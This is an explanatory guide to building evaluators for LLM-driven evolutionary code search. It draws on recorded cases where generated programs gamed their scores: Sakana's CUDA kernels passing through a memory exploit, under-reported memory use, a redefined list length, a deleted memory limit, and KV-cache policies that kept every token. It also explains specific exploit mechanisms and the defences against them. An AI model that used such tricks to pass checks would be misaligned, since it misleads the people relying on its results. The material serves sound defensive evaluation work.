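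When n is a perfect square, the best tiling of an n × n grid has n + 2√n − 3 tiles, which is 2,112 for the competition's 2025 × 2025 grid. A program could use that tiling for perfect squares and the easy tiling, with 2n − 2 tiles, for every other n. It would get full marks but use 4,046 tiles for n = 2024, where 2,112 are enough. Deleting a row and a column that cross at an uncovered square turns the best tiling for 2025 into a valid one for 2024, because every other row and column keeps its one uncovered square and every tile stays a rectangle or disappears. A single test at n = 2024 would have exposed such a program.

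Before a run, the evaluator's designer can write down what all the test inputs have in common and add inputs that don't share it. For a problem about whole numbers, that means including squares and their neighbours, primes, and both odd and even sizes. Some of these should be held out of selection and used only to check the winners.

Faulty tests can also reward cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding models, includes nine programming problems with ambiguous tests. Some tests accept only one of several valid answers, and others contradict the problem statement, for instance by expecting a 0 where the statement asks for positive integers. Models cheated at much higher rates on these problems. A program that solves the problem as stated is unlikely to pass such tests, so a search would favour programs that hard-code the expected output.

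A program can be narrow without being overfitted. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2025) evolves heuristics for one workload on one machine, because no single cache policy is best for every workload. In its comparison of 17 caching algorithms on 106 recorded workloads, no algorithm came first on even half of them. A specialised heuristic needs to work on the same workload later. The recordings in that comparison each cover a week, so an evaluator could score candidates on the first five days and keep the last two as a held-out test. Splitting the requests at random would be a weaker test, because neighbouring requests resemble each other.

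### Overfitting in 121 recorded runs

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 complete runs from four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX). Each run had 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 distinct programs for 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical, and the other ten come from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, where C++ programs compete on optimisation problems. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can rerun a recorded step with something changed, such as the constants in a program or the model that wrote it.

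In the contest problems the search saw only public test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues then re-scored the sequence of best programs from each run on the private cases that AtCoder uses for judging. They expressed the change from the starting program to the final one in AtCoder rating points:

| System | Runs re-scored | Private rating rose | Unchanged | Fell by up to 200 | Fell by more than 200 |
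|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

The paper says that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems, but by these counts it is three (EvoX, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve). That threshold also makes overfitting sound more severe than it was. The nine losses range from 1 point to 1,995, and a fall of 1 or 3 points means very little. Only three runs, a tenth of the total, lost more than 200. (The paper's per-problem list has 35 entries where the counts cover 30 runs, so the totals are slightly uncertain.)

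The 12 runs whose private ratings did not change matter at least as much, because their public scores had risen. Some may contain real improvements too small to overtake another contestant. Still, the public score and the private rating both rose in only 9 of 30 runs.

Switching to another search system does not reliably help. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. On another, ShinkaEvolve gained points and the other three systems lost them. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the system does, which suggests examining the test cases before the search settings.

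A score can also rise because the constants improved while the algorithm stayed the same. To measure this on the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numbers:

1. A language model lists up to eight tunable constants, such as step sizes and cooling rates, and gives a range for each.
2. A script turns those constants into parameters and leaves the rest of the program alone.
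3. Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, tries 24 settings on the original evaluator, the first eight at random.

The tuning gap is the final score of the evolutionary run minus the best score that tuning reaches. A large positive gap means later iterations found an improvement that tuning could not. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, the paper also compares the tuned score with the run's final best score, and tuning matched or beat it in 13. In one run on the Heilbronn triangle problem, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run reached 0.886.

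The mathematical score is the real objective, so these gains are not overfitting, but they are not new algorithms either. The experiment shows that the later iterations added little beyond tuning. It is not evidence against the earlier ones, because the intermediate programs already contain whatever structure the search had found by then. Fifteen programs is also a small sample. But 24 evaluations take very little compute, so anyone who claims that a run discovered a new algorithm can publish the tuned score of an earlier program next to the headline number.

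The dataset also includes a label for each edit's type, assigned by a language model. Changes to constants were the most common, but three rarer types improved the score more often: new external libraries (3.6 times the odds of an improvement), efficiency changes (1.6 times) and changes of algorithm (1.55 times). The model's labels agreed well with a human's on 200 edits overall, but not for external libraries, so the 3.6 figure is the least reliable of the three.

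Pelleriti and colleagues also replayed 36 breakthroughs, sending each saved prompt to a model ten times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, and the median replay reached 76 percent of the original score. The researchers take this as evidence that the gains are broadly reproducible, which seems too generous. If the parent program already had 90 percent of the original score, a replay at 76 percent is worse than the parent and reproduces none of the gain.

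### Picking the luckiest of 1,000 candidates

Many scores contain random noise, for example from the initial weights of a neural network or a simulated stream of customers. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and each measured score is the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. One score exceeds the true value by 3.2s or more with probability 0.00069. The chance that all 1,000 stay below that is

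(1 − 0.00069)^1000 ≈ 0.50.

So half the time the winner's score is inflated by more than 3.2s, and the average inflation is 3.24s. If every candidate's true accuracy is 80 percent and s is one percentage point, the winner will score about 83.2 percent. The average inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.5s for 100 to 3.9s for 10,000.

Averaging each score over k random seeds divides the noise by √k, which is expensive for every candidate. Re-scoring only the leaders is much cheaper, provided that the new score replaces the old one:

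| Procedure | Evaluations | Average inflation of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for each of 1,000 candidates | 1,000 | 3.24s |
| 16 seeds for each | 16,000 | 0.81s |
| One seed for each, then 100 fresh seeds for the top ten | 2,000 | 0.15s |
| The same, then 100 more fresh seeds for the winner | 2,100 | 0 |

The third procedure still picks the best of ten noisy averages, which inflates the winning score by 1.54 × s/10. The last 100 evaluations remove this inflation because they are not used for selection. The author reports their results whether or not they are favorable.

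Noise also makes the search choose worse programs. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of s/2. With one seed each, the winner appears to be 3.6s above the average candidate, but its true quality is only 0.7s above. With 16 seeds each, the winner's apparent lead is smaller, but its true quality is 1.45s above the average, about twice the improvement.

A lucky score can also block later progress. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and a parent's stored score is 3.2s too high, a child that is really better by s outscores the parent only when the child's own noise exceeds 2.2s, which happens 1.4 percent of the time. Re-evaluating the current leaders at intervals and storing their average scores reduces this error.

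### Noise and missing replies in the Gemini probe study

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, a problem with this kind of noise. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The starting program was an attention probe, which weights each word of the request before it computes a score. AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs, and the evaluator scored each one by a weighted error on validation data.

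The validation error dropped sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues believe much of this drop came from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happen to suit the chosen weighting. The evolved probes improved less on test data than the validation curve suggested, but the weighted test error still fell from 3.53 to 2.53 percent, and the search closed about half the gap to the best possible probe.

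Noise probably explains only part of the shortfall. The researchers deliberately gave the test data a different distribution from the validation data. For example, the harmless prompts in the test set are all about programming, while none of those in the validation set are. A smaller gain on the test set could be due to that shift as much as to lucky seeds, and the experiment does not separate the two.

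The results by category show what happened to quantities that the score left out. It excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and false alarms on very long prompts:

| Error rate | Starting probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| False alarms on very long prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
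| Missed attacks, jailbreaks written by Gemini | 43.4% | 27.6% |

The evolved probe is far better at finding attacks in long prompts, but it raises more false alarms there. It misses nearly five times as many known jailbreaks, and an earlier probe from the same run missed 42 percent of them. Performance on the other jailbreaks improved, so leaving a quantity out of the score doesn't guarantee that it gets worse, only that selection won't penalise it if it does. Kramár and colleagues advise tracking several metrics that the search does not optimise, starting with a small run, and working out why the held-out metrics lag before launching a large one.

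That workflow gradually makes the held-out data less independent, because the data indirectly influence selection each time an author changes the evaluator in response to a held-out result. An author who expects several rounds of changes needs one more test set that stays unused until the end.

To reduce the noise, the researchers had the evaluator train each design with several seeds. They also simulated a simplified AlphaEvolve run, drawing true improvements from one random distribution and measurement noise from another, to decide whether further noise reduction was worth the computation. Such a simulation takes minutes to write and can avoid a run that would mostly have selected designs with lucky scores.

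The same project also used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreak prompts. The evaluator counted a missing reply from the model under attack as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited this with prompts so long that they crashed the inference servers. Counting a missing reply as a failure mitigated the problem. In any evaluator, a crash, a timeout or an empty result should never score better than the worst valid answer. If servers also fail for unrelated reasons, the evaluator can retry once before assigning the bad score.

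### Fixed seeds and fresh seeds

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to fix the random seeds and to validate the winners on held-out data after the experiment. With fixed seeds, the same program always gets the same score, which makes bugs easier to find. All candidates also face the same cases, so the noise from the choice of cases partly cancels when their scores are compared. If two candidates' scores each have standard deviation s and a correlation of 0.9 across seeds, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 1.41s to 0.45s. It would take ten times as many independent seeds to get the same precision.

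However, fixing the seed makes the inflation of the winner's score permanent. Suppose the evaluator scores candidates on how many of ten hidden coin tosses they predict correctly. With 1,000 candidates that guess at random, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is 62 percent. If the tosses never change, that candidate will get a perfect score on every rerun, which looks like confirmation. On new tosses, it will get about five right.

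Selection alone achieves this, even when no candidate knows the seed. A language model that can read the seed in its prompt can do far better, because it can write a candidate that computes every test case in advance. If the evaluator always seeds Python's random number generator with 42, the candidate can seed its own copy the same way.

Reproducing a score requires only that the evaluator record the seed, so the author can keep both advantages and still change the cases:

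1. Keep a secret key where neither the candidates nor the prompt can reach it, and derive new seeds from it for each generation.
2. Give every candidate in a generation the same seeds, and re-score the current leaders on them too.
3. Log the seeds with the scores.
4. Reserve a final group of seeds that no generation uses.

With 100 new candidates per generation, re-scoring ten leaders adds ten percent more evaluations. Google Cloud's held-out validation would also catch a winner that overfits the test cases, but only after the run has used its compute on it. Fixed seeds are still reasonable when the test set is so large that s is much smaller than any improvement of interest.

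Google Cloud also suggests running a candidate twice on the same input and rejecting it if the outputs differ. This catches candidates that rely on a lucky random draw, but it also rejects legitimate randomised algorithms unless the evaluator passes them a seed. Wafer, a start-up that works on code for graphics processors, uses a strict version that compares every bit of the two outputs. Its check caught a program that read past the end of its memory and returned whatever was there. A check on every bit would also reject some correct programs that add numbers in a different order on each run, because their last digits vary.

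### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI's first attempt at evolving fast code shows how many ways measuring speed can go wrong. In February 2025 the company announced a system that translated operations from the PyTorch machine-learning library into CUDA kernels and then evolved them for speed. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark, 186 of the kernels ran at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186. For a few operations it claims speed-ups of 50 times or more. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes a larger claim of 10 to 100 times.

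The largest claims were discredited in less than a week. Import AI recounts that a Twitter user examined some of the published kernels and found them bogus. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company admitted the error and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologised, said it had made the evaluation more robust, and promised a revised paper.

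An ordinary-looking evaluator can allow this sort of memory exploit. Suppose it runs PyTorch first to get the correct answer, copies the answer elsewhere and frees the original memory. The candidate then allocates space for its own output, and the allocator may return the same block, which still holds the correct answer. A kernel that does nothing then passes the check in almost no time, and a search that selects for speed will favor it.

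In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran their new system on 200 of the old KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. After they excluded the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana AI's project page now has the paper's title and abstract and does not mention the correction.

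The arithmetic mean is a poor summary here, because one fake speed-up of 120 times raises the mean of 200 tasks by 0.6. It raises the geometric mean by only 2.4 percent and barely moves the median. The median of 1.52 in the first paper is therefore weak evidence of how many of its kernels were false, and the doubtful claims were the speed-ups of 50 times or more.

A genuine speed-up can mean little if the baseline is slow. One of the operations with a claimed speed-up of at least 50 times multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. If the baseline writes out the full n × n diagonal matrix, including the zeros, it does n times as many multiplications as a program that scales each row, so any competent programmer would get a large speed-up. Lange, Sun and colleagues list inefficient baselines among the flaws that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had noted in about 40 KernelBench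 tasks.

The best speedups on the new benchmark are smaller and more believable, at up to 2.5 times over standard PyTorch. The old benchmark tested each task with a single input configuration. The new one uses several, along with several ways of initialising the weights, so that a kernel cannot rely on one pattern. The harness also estimates running time in more than one way.

### Timing a kernel

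Most exploits of a speed test let a candidate skip the work, or do it when the clock is not running. The following procedure closes the common ones:

1. Draw new input shapes and values for each timed run, and prepare them before the clock starts.
2. Fill the output memory with NaN, so that a kernel that writes nothing fails the check.
3. Wait until the GPU is idle, start a clock that belongs to the evaluator, run the candidate, wait until all its work has finished, and stop the clock.
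4. Only then compute the correct answer, and compare it with the output of that timed run.
5. Alternate between the candidate and the baseline, and use the median ratio of their times.
6. Give the worst possible score if any output is wrong.

The second wait in step 3 matters because a program normally hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. A clock that stops at that point measures only how long the request took. Step 4 checks the timed run because a candidate could count its calls, do the work correctly during a separate test, and skip it afterwards. New inputs prevent a candidate from saving its first answer and returning it on every later run.

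Overhead can hide real improvements. Suppose starting a kernel takes 10 microseconds, and a new version cuts the kernel's own running time from 4 microseconds to 2. The measured time falls from 14 microseconds to 12, so a kernel that is twice as fast appears to be only 1.17 times as fast. The search will then favor changes that reduce overhead over changes that speed up the kernel. Larger inputs reduce this problem. Alternating runs, as in step 5, deals with slow changes such as a GPU heating up and lowering its clock speed. The best score from a long run will still be inflated. With timing noise of 2 percent, a 6 percent improvement found among 1,000 candidates may be due to chance.

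A physical limit helps to detect an impossible time. Google Cloud suggests suspicion if an evaluation finishes in microseconds, but for some small functions that is the right answer. A calculated minimum is more precise. The H100, the GPU in both Sakana papers, can move at most about 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. A kernel that has to read one gigabyte and write another needs at least 0.6 milliseconds. If PyTorch takes 0.8 milliseconds, no honest kernel can be more than about 1.3 times as fast, and a reported speed-up of 50 points to the evaluator. (Small inputs can stay in the chip's faster cache, so the limit applies only to large ones.)

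### Numerical tolerance for fast code

A fast kernel rarely gives exactly the same digits as the code it replaces, so the correctness check needs a tolerance. Lange, Sun and colleagues accept a kernel if its output agrees with PyTorch's to within 10⁻⁵. How strict that is depends on the size of the outputs. METR complained that some outputs in KernelBench were so small that precision errors could swamp them. If the correct outputs are around 10⁻⁶ and the tolerance is an absolute 10⁻⁵, a kernel that returns zeros passes.

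The exploit is less obvious when outputs are around 0.01. Rounding such a number to 16 bits changes it by at most 0.000005, which is within the tolerance. A candidate could therefore save memory traffic by writing its results in half precision, even where the author wanted full precision.

METR also noted that some outputs hardly vary between seeds. The average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. A candidate that always returns 0.5 would nearly always pass at a tolerance of 0.001, whatever the seed. The evaluator has to vary the range and typical size of the inputs as well as the seed.

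Another weakness of comparing with PyTorch is that PyTorch's answer contains rounding errors too. Single-precision numbers have a relative rounding error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding a million of them one after another can easily build up a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁵, while adding them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, keeps it to about 10⁻⁶. If the baseline used the first method, a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would reject a candidate that used the second, more accurate one.

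A better tolerance comes from a reference in higher precision:

1. Compute the answer in double precision, or with more digits if the problem is delicate.
2. Measure the baseline's error against this reference over many inputs.
3. Accept a candidate if its error is at most, say, twice the baseline's, plus a tiny constant for cases where the baseline happens to be exact.

The tolerance then adapts to the size of the outputs and the length of the calculation. The reference can be slow, because the evaluator computes it outside the timed part. The factor of two is a judgement about how much accuracy the user would give up for speed, and a search will probably use all the error this allows.

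### Memory use that candidates report themselves

An evaluator should never take a resource measurement from the program it is measuring. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues learned this in an experiment on cache eviction, which means choosing which stored object to delete when a cache is full. A language model wrote complete heuristics for a cache simulator, and an evolutionary loop of fifty iterations scored them on ten recorded workloads. The best heuristics beat the simplest policy (first-in, first-out) by 3 to 5.1 percent.

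In this simulator, each heuristic reports how many bytes of extra data it keeps for each object, and the simulator counts them against the memory budget. All fifty heuristics kept extra data, and Dwivedula and colleagues found that the model consistently under-reported it. This can give a large advantage when objects are small. If an object takes 100 bytes and the heuristic keeps 40 more but reports none, the cache holds 40 percent more objects than its budget allows. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute the gain only "partly" to this loophole and do not say how large that part was. We also don't know whether the model meant to cheat, since a programmer could forget the same line of code, but the score rewarded leaving it out.

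The researchers then repeated the experiment with Claude Code, an agent that can read the simulator's source and test its own work. Its ten heuristics beat first-in, first-out by 36.4 to 46.8 percent and did not use the loophole. Several of them, including the best, overwrote a value they were only allowed to read. The second-best tried to free the same memory twice in a function that deletes objects by name. The evaluator never called that function, so the bug did not affect the score. Both experiments used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. With the agent's tools, the model avoided the earlier flaw but introduced new ones, which the evaluator also missed. Test cases therefore have to exercise every function that real use would call, as well as cover a wide range of inputs.

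VULCAN's remedy is to let the model write only a function that gives each object a score. Fixed code stores the data, counts the memory and deletes objects, much as the fixed greedy procedure in FunSearch kept every cap set valid. Where such a split is impossible, the evaluator has to measure from outside:

| Resource | Measurement the candidate can distort | Measurement from outside |
|---|---|---|
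| Memory | size that the program reports | peak use recorded by the operating system, or bytes counted by the simulator's own allocator |
| Time | a clock inside the candidate, or processor time alone | elapsed time on the evaluator's clock, up to the point where all work has finished |
| Calls to a paid model or a slow simulator | a counter in the candidate | a counter in the service that answers the calls |

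Each of these limits also needs to cover every process the candidate starts. A program can keep its own memory use and processor time low by running its work in a second process, so the evaluator should add up the usage of all the processes and stop them all when the test ends.

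## Keeping candidate code away from the score

A candidate program that reports its own memory use can report too little, and anything else it computes about itself can be wrong in the same way. In the safest design, the candidate only returns its answer as plain data, meaning numbers, text, and lists of these. A separate process that the candidate cannot modify then checks the data and computes the score.

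### Plain data and a separate process

For a construction such as a graph or a packing, one evaluation could go as follows:

1. Start the candidate in a new process, without network access and with limits on time, memory and output size. Use an account that cannot read or change the evaluator's files.
2. Have the candidate write its answer to a single file, for example in JSON, a text format for numbers, strings and lists.
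3. Stop the candidate and every process it started.
4. Read the file in the evaluator's process. Check the type, number and range of the values, and reject anything unexpected.
5. Compute the score from those values and the evaluator's own copy of the problem.

The separate process is needed because Python lets code replace functions used by other code in the same process. A candidate running inside the evaluator's process could replace the square-root function with one that always returns 10. An evaluator that uses this function to measure distances would then calculate that every pair of circles is far apart, even though its own code was unchanged. The separate account stops the candidate from editing the evaluator's files or deleting them, as one evolved program did with its target outputs.

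Candidate code can distort its score even when it cannot edit the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments, AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. But one of the mathematicians reported that AlphaEvolve had created its own type of list and redefined what its length meant.

The study does not include the code, but the mechanism is probably simple. When a Python program gets the length of an object, Python runs one of the object's own methods. A candidate can define a kind of list whose length method always returns 1,000,000. If the evaluator scores a set by its length, a list of three numbers then scores a million. Comparisons, additions and loops work the same way, so a custom number type could pass every test of the form "x is at least y". Checking whether the object is a list does not help, because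 the new type can inherit from Python's built-in list.

JSON removes this exploit because only text passes between the processes. The evaluator builds ordinary lists and numbers from the text, and none of the candidate's methods come with them. Python's pickle format is unsafe here because loading a candidate's pickle file can run the candidate's code inside the evaluator's process. Python's JSON reader doesn't run code from the file, but by default it accepts NaN and infinity, so the evaluator still has to check that every number is finite.

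Some candidates are functions, such as a sorting program or a caching policy, rather than constructions. For these, the evaluator can send the inputs to the candidate's process and receive the outputs while keeping the correct answers in its own process, so the candidate has no answers in its memory to copy.

### Plain data with the wrong contents

The evaluator also has to check the contents of the data. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (August 2026) describes a search in which candidates returned plain lists of whole numbers and still exploited the evaluator.

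As a language model reads a prompt, its KV cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token (a word or part of a word). An eviction policy decides which tokens to delete from the cache. Each candidate was a policy that returned the positions of the tokens to keep. Its score was the model's performance on RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can find information in long texts.

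Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6, while the model with its full cache scored 95.7. At the tested compression of 88 percent, a policy should keep 491 of 4,096 tokens, but these two kept all of them. The original code arranged the positions so that the best k came last, and then took the last k. The language model dropped the second step, so the function returned every position. The evaluator never compared the number of returned positions with the budget.

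With that step restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the best existing method's 70.6. The score of 27.0 may also reflect wasted search. Once a policy keeps every token, its ranking of the tokens no longer affects the score, so selection stops improving the ranking.

The repaired evaluator requires exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. It rejects any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score. The researchers relaxed this rule for policies that keep whole chunks of 20 tokens. These policies must keep at least one position, with no repeats and none out of range, and must keep the same number for every prompt in a batch. A policy that keeps every chunk would pass, so the relaxed rule is safe only if fixed code chooses the number of chunks or the evaluator also sets a maximum, such as the budget plus one chunk.

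*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) reports a similar gap, found when running OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on ten computer systems problems. One task was to balance the load across several GPUs for a model's "experts", which are sub-networks that each handle part of the input. A candidate achieved excellent balance by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight. The researchers fixed this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. In both cases the evaluator measured an answer's quality without first checking that it was complete and within its budget.

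### What evolve-block markers enforce

Many authors rely on evolve-block markers to protect the rest of the program, but the KV-cache study shows that the markers may provide little protection. For a longer run of 1,500 iterations, the researchers limited the evolve block to the formula that ranks the tokens and left the function that selects the k best tokens outside the markers.

At iteration 1073, the best program scored 90.7 at 83 percent compression, close to the 91.2 of the study's best policy. At iteration 1264, a new best program scored 95.6, the same score as with no compression. The language model had again removed the same step, this time from the function that was supposed to be locked. The evaluator for this run evidently did not count the positions either.

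The researchers reported the program from iteration 1073 and discarded the one from iteration 1264. This was the right decision, but they could make it only because they had kept the earlier program. People, not the search, therefore chose the reported result. Two companion runs stalled, so the result comes from a single run, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

The markers around an evolve block are comments, which Python ignores, so they protect code only if the controller enforces them. In OpenEvolve, which the study used, the function that applied each edit did not check whether the text it replaced was inside the block. The researchers propose a change of about ten lines that rejects an edit if the first match is outside the block. Searching only inside the block would be simpler, and would not reject a valid edit when the same text also appears earlier in the file.

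Even enforced markers protect only the text of the fixed code, not its behaviour. Suppose the fixed code above the evolve block sets a memory limit of 80 gigabytes. A line inside the block can set the same variable to 800, and comparing the fixed code before and after the edit will show no difference. The evaluator avoids this problem if it keeps its own copy of the limit in another process.

### Small edits and full rewrites

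A controller can ask the language model for small edits to the file or for a full rewrite. Cheng and colleagues report that full rewrites made exploits more frequent and more subtle. They give two examples but no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The first example comes from Prism, the problem of assigning language models to GPUs at the lowest cost. While rewriting the whole program, the search LLM deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. Using a missing variable normally stops a Python program with an error, but the new program caught the error and continued, so the limit no longer applied.

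In the second example, Cloudcast, the task was to find cheap routes for sending data between clouds. The model should have changed only the function that finds a path, but a full rewrite left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90 percent.

Cheng and colleagues write that the memory limit would have been immutable under small edits, because it could sit outside the evolve block. This is too optimistic for OpenEvolve, which they used for Prism, given what happened at iteration 1264 of the KV-cache run. Small edits make changes to a protected line less likely, because the model has to target that line, whereas in a full rewrite it can lose the line by not copying it.

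Requiring candidates to return plain data would have prevented both exploits, whatever the edit format. In Prism, the candidate could return a list assigning models to GPUs. If it put four 30 GB models on an 80 GB GPU, the evaluator would add up 120 GB and reject the answer. In Cloudcast, the candidate could return a route for every piece of data, and the evaluator could check that each piece reaches every destination before adding up the cost.

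Small edits restrict the search because a child can differ only slightly from its parent. In the KV-cache study, five runs of 500 iterations started from the same five-signal formula. None used the three signals that made the best policy work, although the program could access all three. The best result at 83 percent compression was about 73.

The researchers then narrowed the evolve block to the formula and listed the available signals in the model's input. A run of 500 iterations, still with small edits, reached 90.1. The cause is uncertain because they made both changes at once and ran this version only once. But the result suggests that part of the apparent disadvantage of small edits was due to what the model's input contained.

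Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and switching to full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Code that does not need to evolve should be removed before the switch. Starting the islands from different programs also adds variety, without giving up small edits. On a task of reordering tables so that a language model can process them faster, this raised their best combined score from 0.74 to 0.7755.

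The controller can also preserve the fixed code during a full rewrite by taking only the new evolve block from the model's answer and inserting it between the stored parts. The model can then redesign the algorithm completely without deleting any code outside the block.

### RadonBench: recompute everything from integers

*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these rules to a geometry problem. A set of points with whole-number coordinates is Radon-free if, however one splits it into two parts, the convex hulls of the parts share no point with whole-number coordinates. The open question is whether such a set can have 11 points in three dimensions or 21 in four.

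The language model could change only four functions that build the sets. Each program returned up to 32 arrays. The evaluator checked that each array had the right shape, contained only finite whole numbers, and did not repeat a point. It then recomputed everything else from the coordinates, including the number of shared points that violate the condition. Each program received the score of its best single set, so it could not combine good properties of different sets.

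The checker treats an uncertain outcome as a violation. A program may call the checking function up to 1,000 times during its own search. Further calls return a dummy violation, because an empty list of violations would mean success. The checker also counts a violation if the solver that tests for one stops without a definite answer. These rules can make the checker reject a valid solution, but not accept an invalid one.

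The separation is incomplete because the evaluator imports the candidate into its own process, which also holds the geometry functions and the counter for the 1,000 calls. A candidate could in principle change any of them. Xu and colleagues also saved the coordinate arrays and checked them again with the reference verifier. If run in a fresh process, this second check would expose a false solution, but not a program that had exceeded its 1,000 calls. No run claimed a solution, so the results did not depend on this check. The best sets in both dimensions had one violation.

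### Injecting data and a loss function at run time

Some programs cannot easily return their result as a small file. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) evolved code for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The trained model must reach a loss of 3.28 on validation text, where a lower loss means better predictions.

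The language model could edit any part of the training program, so fixed code outside an evolve block offered no protection. Instead, the environment overwrote the critical parts when the program ran:

- It supplied the training and validation data. Otherwise a candidate could train on the validation text or choose an easier passage.
- It fixed the length of the validation sequences. Longer sequences give the model more context, which usually lowers the loss.
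- It inserted its own loss function. A candidate's version could simply return 3.2.
- It protected the masks that stop the model from seeing later words or other documents. A model that can see the next word can predict it perfectly.

After about 900 programs, the best one trained in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record. The improvement came from storing some large matrices at lower precision. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the injected loss function rules out genuine improvements to the loss calculation. They suggest that a later version could test whether a new loss function is equivalent to the old one.

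Injection protects only what the evaluator's author thought to inject, and only if the candidate cannot overwrite it afterwards. A stricter evaluator would receive the model's predicted probabilities and compute the loss in its own process. But with ten million validation tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have to receive 500 billion probabilities, or about a terabyte at two bytes each, so injection is a reasonable compromise at that size. The evaluator can also test the masks without reading any code, by changing the later words of a passage and checking that the predictions for earlier positions stay the same.

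### Google Cloud's checklist

Google Cloud recommends five general checks to AlphaEvolve users. The table compares them with the failures described above. In the last row, the evaluator checks plain data in a separate process.

| Check | Redefined list | All tokens kept | Locked function changed | Memory limit deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden functions | no | no | no | no |
| Unchanged code outside the block | no | no | yes | yes, if the limit was outside |
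| Two identical runs | no | no | no | no |
| Suspiciously short run time | perhaps | no | no | no |
| Hidden scoring code | less likely to occur | no | no | no |
| Plain data, checked separately | yes | yes, if it counts the positions | yes, if it counts the positions | yes, if it adds up the memory |

**Forbidden functions.** The first check looks for the names sys, os, inspect, eval, exec, getattr and setattr in the program's syntax tree, a structured form of the code that Python builds before running it. It catches a candidate that openly deletes files or inspects the evaluator's variables, but it misses the built-in function that opens files, which is not on the list. Many permitted libraries also load os themselves, so a candidate can reach it through them under another name. The check also rejects some legitimate programs, because getattr has ordinary uses. None of the four failures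 needed a forbidden function. The custom list needed only a class definition, and the two KV-cache exploits came from missing code.

Checking that the code outside the evolve block is unchanged would have caught the program at iteration 1264. Google Cloud suggests comparing either the text or the syntax trees. Comparing trees is usually better because it ignores harmless changes to spacing and comments. Inserting each new evolve block into a stored copy of the fixed code makes the comparison unnecessary. Neither comparing nor inserting detects code inside the block that reassigns a variable outside it.

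**Running the program twice** catches results that depend on chance, but a deterministic exploit passes because it gives the same false answer both times. For example, a custom list class that returns a false length will return the same one on every run.

A run time of a few microseconds suggests a hard-coded answer, which is a useful warning if the program is supposed to solve new cases. In a search for a single construction, such as a record-breaking graph, a valid hard-coded answer is acceptable because it doesn't matter how the program produced it. Checking for short run times also misses slow exploits. For example, a policy that keeps the whole KV cache takes at least as long to evaluate as a legitimate one, because the model still has to process all the tokens.

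**Hidden scoring code.** Google Cloud advises putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see. This prevents the model from reading a tolerance or a random seed and tailoring a program to it. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a setting, includeFullProgramInPrompt, that adds the fixed code around the evolve block to the prompt. It is off by default, and an author who turns it on should keep the scoring code out of the file that contains the evolve block.

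Hiding the evaluator's code from the model does not prevent accidental exploits. The model could drop a step from the KV-cache policy without having seen any of the evaluator. The prompt still needs to state every condition for a valid answer, or the model will waste candidates on invalid ones, but it can leave out the tolerance, the seeds and the code. A file left out of the prompt may still be on the disk, where the candidate program can read it at run time unless its account lacks permission.

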